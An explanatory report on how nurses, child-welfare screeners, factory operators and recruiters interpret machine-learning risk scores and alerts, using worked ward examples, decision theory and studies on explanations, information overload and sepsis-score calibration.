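# How frontline staff read machine-learning outputs, and whether more output helps them decide

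## What frontline staff are shown and what they must decide

Machine-learning models use patterns in the records of earlier cases to estimate something about a new one, such as the chance that a patient will get worse or that a pump will fail. Hospitals, child-protection agencies, factories and employers now show these estimates to the staff who handle the cases. Few of those staff built the model or have much training in statistics, but they must consider its output when deciding whether to call a doctor, send an investigator, stop a machine or invite an applicant to interview. Whoever designs the display decides how much of the output they see, from a single number to a number with a margin of error, a list of reasons, a chart and a second model's result. Each addition gives staff more information but also more to read and interpret, so whether it improves their decisions needs to be tested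 in each setting.

### Who reads the output

One nurse on a general hospital ward in the UK often looks after six to ten patients (Woolfe Loftus, Smith and Aitken, 2025, *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units*). A tool that monitors patients for deterioration, meaning a decline that may end in intensive care, cardiac arrest or death, competes for that nurse's attention with the patients' other needs. The nurse must decide whether to go and look, repeat the measurements sooner, or call for help.

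In US child-protection agencies, screeners read reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator to the family. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 screening meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. The teams reviewed roughly five reports per meeting and spent an average of about 12 minutes on each, with a range of 1 to 40. They spent most of that time reading the family's history and the new report, and the first round of deliberation averaged under three minutes. Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sibyl*, observed teams in a Colorado county spending five to ten minutes per case and deciding after one or two minutes of discussion.

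Factory staff read model output in between other jobs. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, describes operators in a German car maker's chassis division who receive warnings when sensor readings cross set limits. They judge whether each warning matters while starting and stopping the plant, supplying it with parts and doing basic repairs. A manager who supervises a series of machines receives more of these warnings and, the operators assumed, has less experience of any one machine.

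Recruiters have the most cases to review. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, gives the example of a company receiving around 10,000 applications for 100 roles in its *Key findings* on automated recruitment. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025), one advertised post for a junior software engineer drew 34,493 applications.

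The Douglas County screeners had to turn a score between 1 and 20 into a yes or a no for one family at a time, without the option of deferring. One of them called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". A data analyst, by contrast, can look at thousands of cases together, compare error rates, and return to a doubtful case later with a better model.

They also answer for the result personally. Zytek and colleagues reviewed 55 papers on machine learning and explainability, and they list a lack of accountability, or of protection from it, among the problems that make a model hard to use. In one Douglas County meeting, staff worried that if they decided to leave a family alone, a supervisor would overturn the decision "because of the score". For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 Australian intensive-care nurses and doctors.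 Similarly, one junior doctor expected such tools to become "bargaining chips" within a clinical team, because people will trust data in black and white over a colleague's gut feeling.

Frontline staff know things about the case that the model usually does not. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial of a child-welfare score in another large Colorado county. The model did not use the current allegation, because the text of incoming reports did not reach the servers that computed the score. A child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse could therefore score low, even though state law requires an investigation. The Douglas County screeners knew the allegation, how far they could trust the person reporting it, which adults the child actually lived with, and whether a social worker was already visiting. *When Nurses Worry* describes a hospital nurse's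 unease about a familiar patient as often being an early sign of decline that scores based on vital signs may miss.

The model's advantage is that it can process many records consistently. Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, can open hundreds of data elements on the people named in a call, but *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) notes how hard it is to use them systematically every time. The county's tool reduces them to one number. Staff then have a few minutes to combine that number with what the worker knows about the call.

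### What one display can carry

An output layer is one kind of information that a display adds to a case. The first layer is usually a risk score, a number that ranks cases or estimates how likely an event is. The Epic Deterioration Index, used at hundreds of hospitals, combines 31 clinical measures into a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes.

A threshold is the score above which the system raises an alert or recommends action. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) examines the Epic index at Stanford Hospital, where the threshold was 65. When a patient's score reached it, the nurse and the physician both received an automatic alert to meet and work through a checklist. The alert did not require any particular treatment. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant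 Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* describes a similar system at a Romanian hospital, which sends prioritised alerts to the nursing station and leaves treatment decisions to the staff.

A threshold can also decide a case before anyone reads it. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) warns applicants that if they score below the cut-off, they may be rejected before a recruiter sees their application. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers are probably deciding this way, without the meaningful human involvement that would exempt them from the UK's rules on solely automated decisions.

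A display can also show uncertainty, meaning how far off the estimate might be, as a range around the score, a grade of confidence, or a list of possible answers. People easily confuse uncertainty with probability. In the tool that Grimon and Mills tested, a score of 20 corresponded to a 48% chance that the child would enter foster care within two years. If the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the event happens, about 48 in 100 children with that score will enter foster care in that time. A range of, say, 35% to 60% would show how firmly the data support the 48% figure. Six of the 14 clinicians in the Australian interviews wanted a display to include the model's certainty or its potential for bias.

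An explanation is information about how the model reached its output for a case. Rahman and colleagues showed their interviewees a ward prototype that listed the three factors that contributed most to a patient's predicted risk. They generated the list using two different methods. For one patient, the top factor from the first method matched the vital sign that had set off the alarm, but none of the three factors from the second method did. The prediction was correct in both cases, so a correct prediction can come with a questionable explanation.

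Charts show how a measure changes over time or how several measures compare. The same prototype included the patient's vital signs over the previous 24 hours. Ten of the 14 clinicians asked for actionable data like this, such as physiological trends, rather than isolated routine figures.

Herrmann's other case is a pump manufacturer whose service team monitors customers' pumps remotely. The team has trend graphs, warnings from fixed rules based on past malfunctions, and a machine-learning detector that picks out readings unlike the rest. The detector is meant to catch faults that no rule covers yet, so it will sometimes flag a pump that has triggered no rule-based warning.

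The last layer is a written summary or report. On the recruitment platform that Aka and colleagues studied, a language model interviews each applicant for 30 to 40 minutes. The recruiter then gets a report with a rating for each skill, an overall score from 0 to 100, an automated proctoring score, and a link to the video and full transcript.

Recruiters mostly do not open that link. The Douglas County display showed a chart of foster-care placement rates beside the score, but the screeners discussed only the score. In the Grimon and Mills trial, the percentage was in a corner of the screen, and the workers knew about it but appear to have discussed only the 1-to-20 number. Staff do not necessarily use every layer they are shown, so any claim that an added layer helped has to address whether they used it.

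Output is "multi-dimensional" when a person has to combine several such layers, or several variables within one layer, to make a single choice. For example, a pump technician may see a drifting trend line, no rule-based warning and an outlier flag, and must use all three signals to decide whether to call the customer.

### Two kinds of "more" and three kinds of "easier"

"More output" can mean more information per case, and this helped recruiters choose applicants in an experiment by Aka and colleagues. They randomly assigned 1,108 applicants who had completed an AI interview to recruiters who saw either a résumé and match score or both of those plus a report on the interview. Hiring managers, who did not know which recruiter had picked whom, then interviewed the shortlisted applicants. They passed 46% of those chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it, a difference of 17.5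 percentage points with a standard error of 8.5. The difference is barely statistically significant at the usual threshold, the study measured interview results rather than job performance, and two of the four authors are affiliated with the company that runs the platform.

But the report contained new evidence. About a fifth of the applicants who completed the interview in the team's second experiment had listed a required skill that the AI then rated "Not Familiar", which a recruiter could hardly have learned from the résumé. The Colorado score, by contrast, condensed records that workers could nearly always have looked up themselves. Both count as more output per case, but there is little reason to expect new facts to have the same effect as a summary of existing ones.

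"More output" can also mean more cases flagged. In the chassis plant, many of the early warnings were false, and every one required an on-site inspection. The operators coped by pooling the warnings and deciding which were urgent. The burden here is walking to the machine, so a better explanation on the screen would reduce it only if it let operators safely skip some trips.

"Easier" can also mean less mental effort, less time, or a better decision, and in practice one can improve without the others. The Stanford alert added a meeting and a checklist to the day. Gallo and colleagues compared patients whose highest scores fell just above and just below 65, and estimated that the alert and the meeting together cut emergency calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). Decisions seem to have improved even though staff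 had more work to do.

In Douglas County, the score often reassured staff but did little else. When it agreed with the team, staff took it as confirmation: "If your decision is supported," one said, "you're good." Eiermann and colleagues found that a high score changed only two decisions in 207 reports. A separate evaluation by Fitzpatrick and colleagues, which Grimon and Mills describe, found that a similar tool slightly shortened team discussions, but the evaluation had too little statistical power to detect any effect on the children.

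Grimon and Mills followed the children through hospital records. Access to the score reduced admissions for injury by 21%, although the workers did not investigate more of the high-scoring families. The meeting notes suggest that, with the history already condensed, the teams paid more attention to the current allegation and to what had changed in the family, which could explain the reduction. If so, the workers were using their effort better, and a questionnaire asking them whether the tool had made the job easier might have missed that benefit.

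### A ward of 1,000 patients

Suppose a hospital ward admits 1,000 patients, and 50 of them will deteriorate. That share is realistic, since *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems* gives estimates of 5% to 10% for severe adverse events among inpatients. The ward's tool flags 80% of the patients who will deteriorate and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. For simplicity, each patient sets off at most one alert.

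| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient will deteriorate | 40 true alerts | 10 misses | 50 |
| Patient will not deteriorate | 95 false alerts | 855 correct silences | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the tool's 135 alerts, 40 are right, so its positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are right) is about 30%. The share is low even though the tool catches 80% of the patients who deteriorate, because stable patients outnumber them nineteen to one and the tool wrongly flags 10% of the stable patients. An alert still raises a patient's chance of deteriorating from 5% to 30%, and the absence of one lowers it to a little over 1%. But if checking an alert takes ten minutes, the ward spends 22.5 hours on checks, nearly 16 of them on patients who were stable.

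Real tools often do worse than the invented one, so its nurses have an easier time than many. In the hospital's own validation, the Stanford threshold had a positive predictive value of about 20% and caught about 20% of events. *MultiCardioNet* cites a review in which statistical and machine-learning models gave 4.9 alerts for each true case found and older scores gave 7.1, compared with 3.4 on the invented ward. Woolfe Loftus and colleagues mention a Dutch higher-care unit with 19 false alerts for every true one. According to *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, common early warning scores often detect fewer than a quarter of events.

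Overreliance means following the model when it is wrong. On this ward it can happen in two cells of the table. A nurse may escalate the care of one of the 95 falsely flagged patients because of the alert, even though the bedside examination suggests otherwise. Or the nurse may take no action for one of the 10 missed patients because no alert came. The second error is more dangerous and harder to notice. Nadaf, Bench and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 UK nurses for *Critical Points of Risk in Registered Nurses' Use*, a study of a national early warning score, and identified junior nurses' overreliance on the score as a risk to patients.

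Underreliance means rejecting the model when it is right. Typically, a nurse who has answered several false alerts in a row dismisses the next one, which belongs to one of the 40 correctly flagged patients. The habit is understandable because a nurse who dismissed every alert on this ward would be right 70% of the time, but that nurse would also ignore every deteriorating patient the tool had found. Calling a doctor to one of the 855 correctly unflagged patients is also underreliance, though it usually does little harm.

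Both terms apply to what the nurse decides after going to the bedside to check an alert, not to the check itself. A decision that departs from the model's recommendation is an override. The terms also depend on how the patient turns out, which nobody knows at the time. A nurse who examines a flagged patient carefully, finds nothing and takes no further action may have made a sensible override, even if the patient turns out to be one of the 40.

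## Deciding how much output to show

Suppose a hospital's alert system works, and someone proposes adding a panel beside each alert to show the reasons for it or a chart of recent readings. The panel can make nurses' decisions worse, even though they can always ignore it. In decision theory, extra information can't harm the decisions of a reader who has unlimited time and makes no mistakes, but real nurses have limited time and do make mistakes. The same theory gives a way to work out how good the panel has to be to help them.

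### Why free information never hurts an ideal reasoner

In decision theory, information is worth something only if it can change what a person does. Suppose a person has to choose an action *a* without knowing the true state *s* of the case, and *u(a, s)* measures how well each action turns out in each state. The value of information of a signal *v*, such as an alert, is the gain in the expected result from seeing it before choosing:

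Value = Σ p(v) · max E[u(a, s) | v] − max E[u(a, s)]

The part before the minus sign is the average result of taking the best action for each signal, where p(v) is how often that signal appears. The part after it is the result of always taking the one action that is best overall. The difference cannot be negative, because someone who sees the signal can still take that one action every time.

On the ward of 1,000 patients described earlier, 50 patients will deteriorate, and 40 of the tool's 135 alerts are right. Suppose that missing a patient who deteriorates is as bad as having to do 10 extra reviews, and that a review always catches the problem. Without the tool, the hospital can review all 1,000 patients or review nobody, which is as bad as doing 500 reviews. (Real nurses would find some of the 50 unaided.) With the tool, the hospital reviews the 135 flagged patients and misses 10 who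 deteriorate, which is equivalent to 235 reviews. The alerts therefore save the equivalent of 265 reviews compared with reviewing nobody, the better option without the tool.

With these costs, a review is worth doing if the patient's chance of deteriorating is above 10%, since 10% of 10 units is the 1 unit that a review costs. Flagged patients have a chance of about 30% and the rest about 1%, so the best policy is to review every flagged patient and nobody else.

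The statistician David Blackwell proved a more general result in the early 1950s. Suppose someone can produce one signal from another without knowing anything more about the case, as a photocopier makes a blurred copy of a page. An ideal reasoner then does at least as well with the original as with the copy, whatever the decision and however serious each possible mistake.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has the case's data and the model's prediction (Proposition 1). Software produces the explanation from the data and the prediction by a fixed rule, so an ideal reasoner could work it out unaided. Seeing it doesn't change the probability of each state, so the best action stays the same.

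By the same argument, an ideal reasoner with all of the model's inputs would gain nothing from the prediction either. Yet the Colorado score that Grimon and Mills tested reduced children's injury admissions, even though it only condensed existing records. The workers were evidently missing useful information in those records. Anyone who adds an explanation to a display is likewise betting that staff cannot extract everything useful from the data in the time they have.

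Guo and colleagues describe several ways a reader can fall short of an ideal reasoner. A nurse may overlook a falling blood pressure in a long list of data, and a short list of the main factors could help. Another nurse may judge the risk correctly but choose badly under time pressure, and could use the explanation as a quick check on whether the prediction makes sense. But a nurse who doesn't know how the model's predictions or the patient's data relate to outcomes has nothing to check the explanation against. That nurse would do better with a plain statement of how often the model is right, even though an ideal reasoner would already know it.

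### Measuring what an explanation could add

Guo and colleagues propose three measures, which a hospital could calculate in order before paying for a new display.

The theoretical value is the most that anyone could gain by using a case's data instead of treating every case alike. It depends on the decision and the data but not on the explanation. If it is small, no explanation of those data is likely to help much.

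The human-complementary value accounts for what staff already know. It is the gap between the best possible use of the data and the best possible use of the decisions staff make without the explanation. If those decisions already reflect almost everything in the data, an explanation can add little.

The behavioural value, which can be negative, is the difference in actual results between people who see the explanation and people who do not, ideally measured in a randomized trial.

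Their worked example is a doctor who uses a chest X-ray to decide whether to order a biopsy for heart disease. Ordering a biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and not ordering one scores 0.5 either way. The true answers came from two blood tests in a set of hospital records. The theoretical value was about 0.12, or roughly 25% of the score available without any information about the individual patient. The team then generated four types of explanation: two feature attributions, which estimate how much each input contributed to the prediction, and two that showed the doctor a similar past case. The similar cases contained more information on their own than the attributions did, but all four contained much less than 0.12, so most of the possible gain would have to come from reading the X-ray better.

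No doctors took part in this example. The team produced the "human" decisions by applying a rule to labels from radiologists' reports. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12. If the two values are about equal, the rule's decisions were worth almost nothing by themselves, which makes the rule a poor stand-in for a radiologist. The example shows how to do the calculation, but it is weak evidence about what radiologists need.

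The team also reanalysed two experiments with real people. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, which they were not very good at unaided. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13). Highlighting random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10), so much of the benefit may have had little to do with which words were highlighted. In the other experiment, participants judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. The explanations added almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, and they changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Measuring the human-complementary value beforehand would have predicted this result.

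In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) call this kind of gap an information complementarity, meaning that one party has useful information that the other's decisions do not yet reflect. They give a method for estimating it from past cases. On the ward, an analyst would first use only the nurses' decisions to predict which patients deteriorated, and work out the best action for each patient from those predictions. The analyst would then repeat this using the nurses' decisions and the new layer together. The improvement in the average result is the most the layer could add for nurses who used it perfectly.

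A record of yes-or-no decisions can make this estimate too high. A nurse who was nearly certain and a nurse who was barely persuaded both appear as "yes", so a layer that repeats what they already knew can seem to add information. Asking nurses to write down a probability before they see the layer would reduce the problem.

The same paper reports a crowdsourced experiment on explanations designed around this gap. Participants saw either a standard feature attribution or that attribution plus a second one showing which inputs accounted for the information missing from human decisions. Compared with people working without AI, participants who saw both attributions reduced their errors more than those who saw only the standard one. More output helped in this case, and the added attribution addressed information that people were known to be missing.

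### What an extra panel has to achieve

Suppose the ward adds a panel of reasons beside each alert, and the reasons lead nurses to dismiss 5 of the 40 true alerts. The ward saves 5 reviews but misses 5 more patients, so its costs rise from 235 to 280. To get back to 235, the panel must also lead nurses to dismiss 45 of the 95 false alerts.

| | Reviews | Missed patients | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
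| No tool, no reviews | 0 | 50 | 500 |
| Alerts only | 135 | 10 | 235 |
| Panel, 5 true alerts dismissed | 130 | 15 | 280 |
| Panel, 5 true and 45 false alerts dismissed | 85 | 15 | 235 |

Dismissing a true alert causes a net loss of 9 units, because it avoids a review but misses a patient. Dismissing a false alert gains 1 unit. For a net gain, the panel therefore has to help nurses dismiss more than nine false alerts for every true one. Dismissing alerts at random would remove only about 2.4 false alerts for every true one, the same ratio as among all the alerts.

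The required ratio rises with the weight given to a missed patient. If that weight were 20 instead of 10, the panel would break even only if nurses dismissed all 95 false alerts along with the 5 true ones. Above 20, the ward would not have enough false alerts to make up for the 5 missed patients.

Reading the panel also takes time, and Blackwell's result applies only to signals that take no time or other resources to use. If a review takes ten minutes and the panel takes one minute to read, reading it for all 135 alerts takes as long as 13.5 reviews. Nurses would then have to dismiss 59 false alerts instead of 45.

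A panel can also be accurate without improving decisions. Suppose it sorts the alerts into 60 "high" alerts, of which 25 are right, and 75 "moderate" alerts, of which 15 are right. The moderate patients have a 20% chance of deteriorating, which is above the 10% cut-off, so nurses should still review both groups. If nurses take "moderate" to mean that they can skip the review, they save 75 reviews but miss 15 more patients. With each missed patient counted as 10 reviews, the total loss rises from 235 to 310.

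Suppose a different panel puts 50 alerts, only 2 of them true, in a "low" group. Those patients' chance of deteriorating is 4%, so nurses can skip them, and the cost falls to 205. Unlike the other panel, this one moves some patients below the cut-off.

### How extra output can make decisions worse

One problem is that people can consider only a few interacting variables together. In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) gave people bar graphs in which the effect of each variable depended on the others, and asked them to complete written descriptions of the pattern. People were significantly slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and did no better than chance with five. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) reports that the 30 participants were academics and that their confidence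 fell as the problems became more complex.

This limit applies when people cannot split the problem into parts. How worrying a fast heart rate is can depend on whether the patient has a fever, has just been walking, and takes a drug that slows the heart, so a nurse has to consider all four facts together. But a nurse can work through a checklist of ten separate items one at a time, so the result does not justify a rule that no screen should have more than four numbers. *The Magical Mystery Four* gives a similar limit of 3 to 5 meaningful items for what young adults can hold in working memory. However, *Reading a graph is like reading a paragraph* (Boger and Franconeri, 2024) found that chart readers may overlook important relationships in graphs with as few as four values.

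Halford suggested that overloaded workers may give up or, more seriously, switch to a simpler version of the task that leaves something out. For example, a pump technician with a trend line, a fixed rule and an outlier detector might look only at the rule. The technician would still reach a decision, and perhaps nobody would notice that it was based on only one of the three signals.

Extra information can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy* (Slovic, 1973) described research on handicappers, who predict the results of horse races. In Richards Heuer's account of the research, quoted in *Thinking about the information basis of analysis* (2012), eight experienced handicappers chose from a list of 88 variables, such as the jockey's record and the weight each horse carried. They predicted past races using the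 5 variables they considered most important, then 10, 20 and 40. On average, they were no more accurate with 40 variables than with 5, but their confidence rose steadily.

The psychologist Stuart Oskamp had found something similar in 1965. He gave 32 judges, including clinical psychologists, a patient's case history in four instalments and asked the same 25 multiple-choice questions after each one. Their average confidence rose from about 33% to 53%, but their accuracy stayed below 30% (guessing would have scored 20%).

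Both studies are small, and the handicappers had picked their best variables first, so the later ones were bound to be less useful. A new layer on a hospital display might be much more useful than a handicapper's fortieth choice. Still, if a designer asks staff whether a layer makes them feel surer of their decisions, they could say yes even if the layer has not improved those decisions.

The studies closest to everyday decisions come from Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020), in *How causal information affects decisions*. They asked 1,718 people online to advise a new college student who wanted to avoid gaining weight. Some participants also saw a short text or a diagram showing what affects body weight. The correct answer was to maintain a healthy diet, which 88.8% of people chose with no extra information, compared with 82.7% of those who saw the text and 80.1% of those who saw the diagram.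 Most of the difference seems to come from people choosing a 30-minute walk every weekend instead, a reasonable but weaker option. A repeat with new participants gave similar results.

The diagrams did help people with an unfamiliar problem. On a question about managing type 2 diabetes, correct answers rose from 69.9% to 86.6% among people without the condition. Among people with it, they fell from 61.5% to 50%, but those groups had only 13 and 10 members and the fall was not statistically significant. The evidence that causal information harms experienced people therefore comes mainly from the weight question, where the team assumed that most people had experience. In a later experiment on retirement savings, causal information lowered accuracy from 70.3% to 58.0%, and the team found no significant difference between people with and without investment experience. Experience may be part of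 the explanation, but these results do not establish that it is.

A follow-up with 337 people found the same overall pattern. *Causal information changes how we reason* (Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues, 2025) reports that 61.6% of answers were correct with no information, 53.5% with text and 50.1% with a diagram. Participants who said they relied only on the diagram tended to do better, while those who found that a text partly matched their beliefs tended to do worse. People seem to have difficulty combining new information with what they already know. This matters for nurses and caseworkers, who are included in the process because they know things that aren't captured in the model.

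The participants were online volunteers advising fictional people, so the effect may not be the same size on a ward. Experiments on apartment prices point to a similar risk, because people who could see a model's inner workings were worse at correcting its large errors.

### Whether there is a best amount

Many discussions of information overload use an inverted U, a curve on which decisions improve as people get more information, reach a peak and then get worse. If the curve were reliable, a designer could find the peak and show that much output.

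*Decision-aware User Simulation Agent for Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the curve to consumer research by Jacoby and colleagues in 1974. Jacoby's team measured the information load on shoppers by multiplying the number of products by the number of facts about each one, so six facts about each of four products counted as the same load as two facts about each of twelve.

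A shopper choosing at random picks the best of four products 25% of the time and the best of twelve about 8% of the time, so accuracy can fall as products are added even without overload. J. Edward Russo reanalysed the data in the same year and concluded the opposite, that more information had helped.

Later researchers separated the number of products from the amount of information about each one. According to Li and colleagues, more facts about each product can improve decisions up to a point, after which the benefit levels off, while more products can make decisions worse if choosing between them involves difficult trade-offs. For frontline staff, adding layers of output to each case is like adding facts about a product, and adding cases to the queue is like adding products. Evidence that shoppers struggle to choose among 24 kinds of jam therefore doesn't support showing a nurse fewer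 facts about one patient.

The position of any peak would also vary between people and tasks. Li and colleagues draw on a meta-analysis of 99 experimental results in which overload depended on how complex the options were, how difficult the task was and how sure people were of their preferences. A designer could not assume that the best amount of output in one setting would also be best in another.

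More fundamentally, the amount of information may be the wrong thing to measure. Kleinberg and Marsh (2023), in *Less is more*, tested causal diagrams on twelve everyday topics, such as saving money and buying a house. With diagrams showing only what was relevant to the question, 74.6% of answers were correct, compared with 54.0% with no diagram and 58.6% with a full diagram of 12 factors. Adding two factors to the short diagram cut its score to 63.3%. But in another of their experiments, 81.1% of answers were correct when the relevant part of the full diagram was highlighted, compared with 65.1% when it wasn't. Both versions contained the same amount of information, so no curve based on amount could explain the difference.

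These results support directing attention over simply removing information. However, the researchers knew the right answer and could choose or highlight the part of the diagram that led to it, while the designer of a ward display does not know in advance which reading will matter for the next patient. Directing attention can also push people toward a particular option. In one question about losing weight, a short diagram raised the share of people who recommended skipping food adverts from 1% to 44%, while the share recommending eating more vegetables fell from 96% to 55%.

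Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, offer a newer explanation for the inverted U called autonomy depletion. They propose that explanations make people question their own judgment, which uses up mental effort and reduces their sense of control until they stop engaging with the system. In their equations, the sense of control tends to change at a rate of 0.10 − 0.05*I* − 0.01*I*², where *I* is the amount of information on a scale from 0 to 5. It tends to shrink once *I* passes about 1.5.

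Nobody has yet confirmed this proposal with human data, though tests with people are under way. Margondai and Mouloua chose the numbers in that equation to reproduce an inverted U, and they gave decision quality a formula that rises and then falls. Their simulations, with 5,000 runs per condition, show that the computer results match the equations, but they cannot show that people behave this way. The location of the peak is also unclear, because the printed formula for decision quality, 10*I* · exp(−0.04*I*²), peaks at about 3.5, while the table of results peaks at 2.

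The two studies that Margondai and Mouloua cite do not establish the curve either. A 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues compared ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, such as having them decide first or wait. It did not increase the amount of explanation in steps, so it could not have found a peak. They cite a 2021 paper by Wanner and colleagues as reporting that physicians scored 55% with explanations of the whole model and 81% to 87% with explanations of single cases. The paper's title describes a different subject, the trade-off between algorithms' performance and their explainability. Even if the figures are right, they compare two kinds of explanation, and showing a peak requires at least three amounts of the same kind.

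People can certainly be overloaded, but the inverted U does not help a designer predict when. A designer can tell whether a display is below or above the peak only by testing whether another layer helps or hurts.

### A rule for adding a layer

A sensible rule is to show a layer by default only if it helps the staff who will use it make better decisions, after accounting for the time it takes to read and the mistakes it causes.

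Before building anything, the designer should name the decision the layer could change. On the ward, this means identifying patients whom the layer would move across the 10% cut-off. If there are none, the layer has no value for that decision. The designer should then use past cases to check whether the layer adds anything to the decisions staff already make. Both checks take little effort and can rule a layer out, but neither can show that staff will use it well.

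That takes a trial in which some staff see the layer and others do not. For a panel that appears beside alerts, the ward can add up the result as follows:

Net gain = *cF* − (*m* − *c*)*T* − *rN*

Here *F* is the number of extra false alerts that nurses dismiss because of the panel, and *T* is the number of extra true alerts they dismiss. The loss is *c* for each review, *m* for each missed patient, and *r* for reading the panel on each of *N* alerts. With the values used above, a panel that leads nurses to dismiss 60 extra false alerts and 2 extra true ones has a net gain of 60 − 18 − 13.5 = 28.5 units. If they dismiss 6 extra true alerts instead of 2, the ward has a net loss of 7.5 units.

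Because the answer depends so heavily on a few patients, a small trial can be misleading. Suppose nurses using the panel dismiss none of the 40 true alerts on one ward. The real dismissal rate could still be as high as about 7%, which would mean roughly three more missed patients per 1,000 and a loss of about 26 units. To rule this out, a hospital needs to run the trial on several wards or for longer.

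Staff may need some layers for other purposes, such as answering a complaint or checking whether the model still works properly. The designer can put these one click away so they do not take up time on every case.

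## Reading a risk score and the alerts it sets off

Suppose a nurse opens a patient's record and sees a sepsis score of 30. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. To use the score, the nurse needs to know which event it predicts, over what period and for which patients. They also need to know what kind of number it is, whether it fits the patients at this hospital, and what the alert threshold implies. A hospital can work out the answers once and display them beside the score.

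### What a score of 30 means

The event a risk score predicts may be narrower than its name. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model at four US health systems. It counted patients as having sepsis only if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics, and the patients' organ function had worsened, so it left out septic patients whom nobody treated.

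The definition of sepsis also affects how good a model looks. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers found that the first version of Epic's model performed much worse than the company had reported. One of them said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone (University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

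The prediction period can matter even more. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Staff would have to check 4 to 8 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis at any point later in the stay, but 21 to 35 to find one who developed it within 12 hours. A nurse deciding what to do on this shift needs the 12-hour figure. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation specifies both the period and the patients for its deterioration model, which predicts decline within 12 hours on intermediate-care units.

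The same score can also mean different things in different hospitals. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare, in Atlanta, at 37. At those thresholds, a score of 30 would have set off an alert in Michigan but not at Emory, although both had tuned the model to their own past patients.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that the accuracy of an untuned version of the same model, with a threshold of 25, differed greatly by age at three Boston-area hospitals. Sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34, yet alerts were right less often for the older group (14% against 23%). The model wrongly flagged about a third of the older patients who did not have sepsis and under 1% of the younger ones. But it missed nearly two-thirds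 of sepsis cases in the younger group.

Next, the nurse needs to know whether 30 is a probability, a rank or a number of points. Tuttle and colleagues note that the Epic score is not an absolute probability, although it runs from 0 to 100 and looks like a percentage. A rank of 12 out of 20 does not mean a 60% probability either, though caseworkers may treat a middle rank as neutral.

Staff need a table to convert a points score into a risk. In *Implementing a sepsis prediction score in out-of-hours primary care*, Loots, van Vught and colleagues (2025) gave Dutch family doctors a six-point score and a pocket card for converting points into a risk of sepsis. The card gave the risk as 3% for 0 or 1 point, 29% for 2 or 3 points, and 76% for 4 to 6 points. Going from 1 point to 2 raised the stated risk almost tenfold. The doctors found the score easy to use, but reported that it influenced their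 decision about a hospital referral for only 15 of 271 patients.

A missing score does not mean that a patient is at low risk. Epic advises against using its sepsis score in the first hour of care unless a blood count is available. In Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the definition before they had a usable score.

### Checking calibration against past cases

Even if a display gives probabilities, the hospital has to check them against its own patients. Suppose the tool on the invented ward of 1,000 patients shows each patient's chance of deteriorating and sets off an alert at 20%. An analyst groups past patients by the chance the tool gave them and counts how many in each group deteriorated.

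| Stated chance | Patients | Average stated chance | Expected to deteriorate | Deteriorated | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 700 | 2% | 14 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 5% to under 20% | 165 | 12% | 20 | 6 | 4% |
| 20% to 50% | 90 | 30% | 27 | 18 | 20% |
| Over 50% | 45 | 60% | 27 | 22 | 49% |
| All | 1,000 | 9% | 88 | 50 | 5% |

The tool's stated risks add up to 88 expected deteriorations, but only 50 patients deteriorated, so it overstates the risk by about three-quarters. The actual rate still rises from each group to the next, so the tool ranks the groups correctly. Nurses can use the score to decide whom to see first, but they should read "30%" as about 20%.

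The top group has only 45 patients, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 63%, and that row alone does not show that 60% is too high. The total is firmer evidence because, if the stated chances were correct, luck would rarely move it more than about 16 away from 88.

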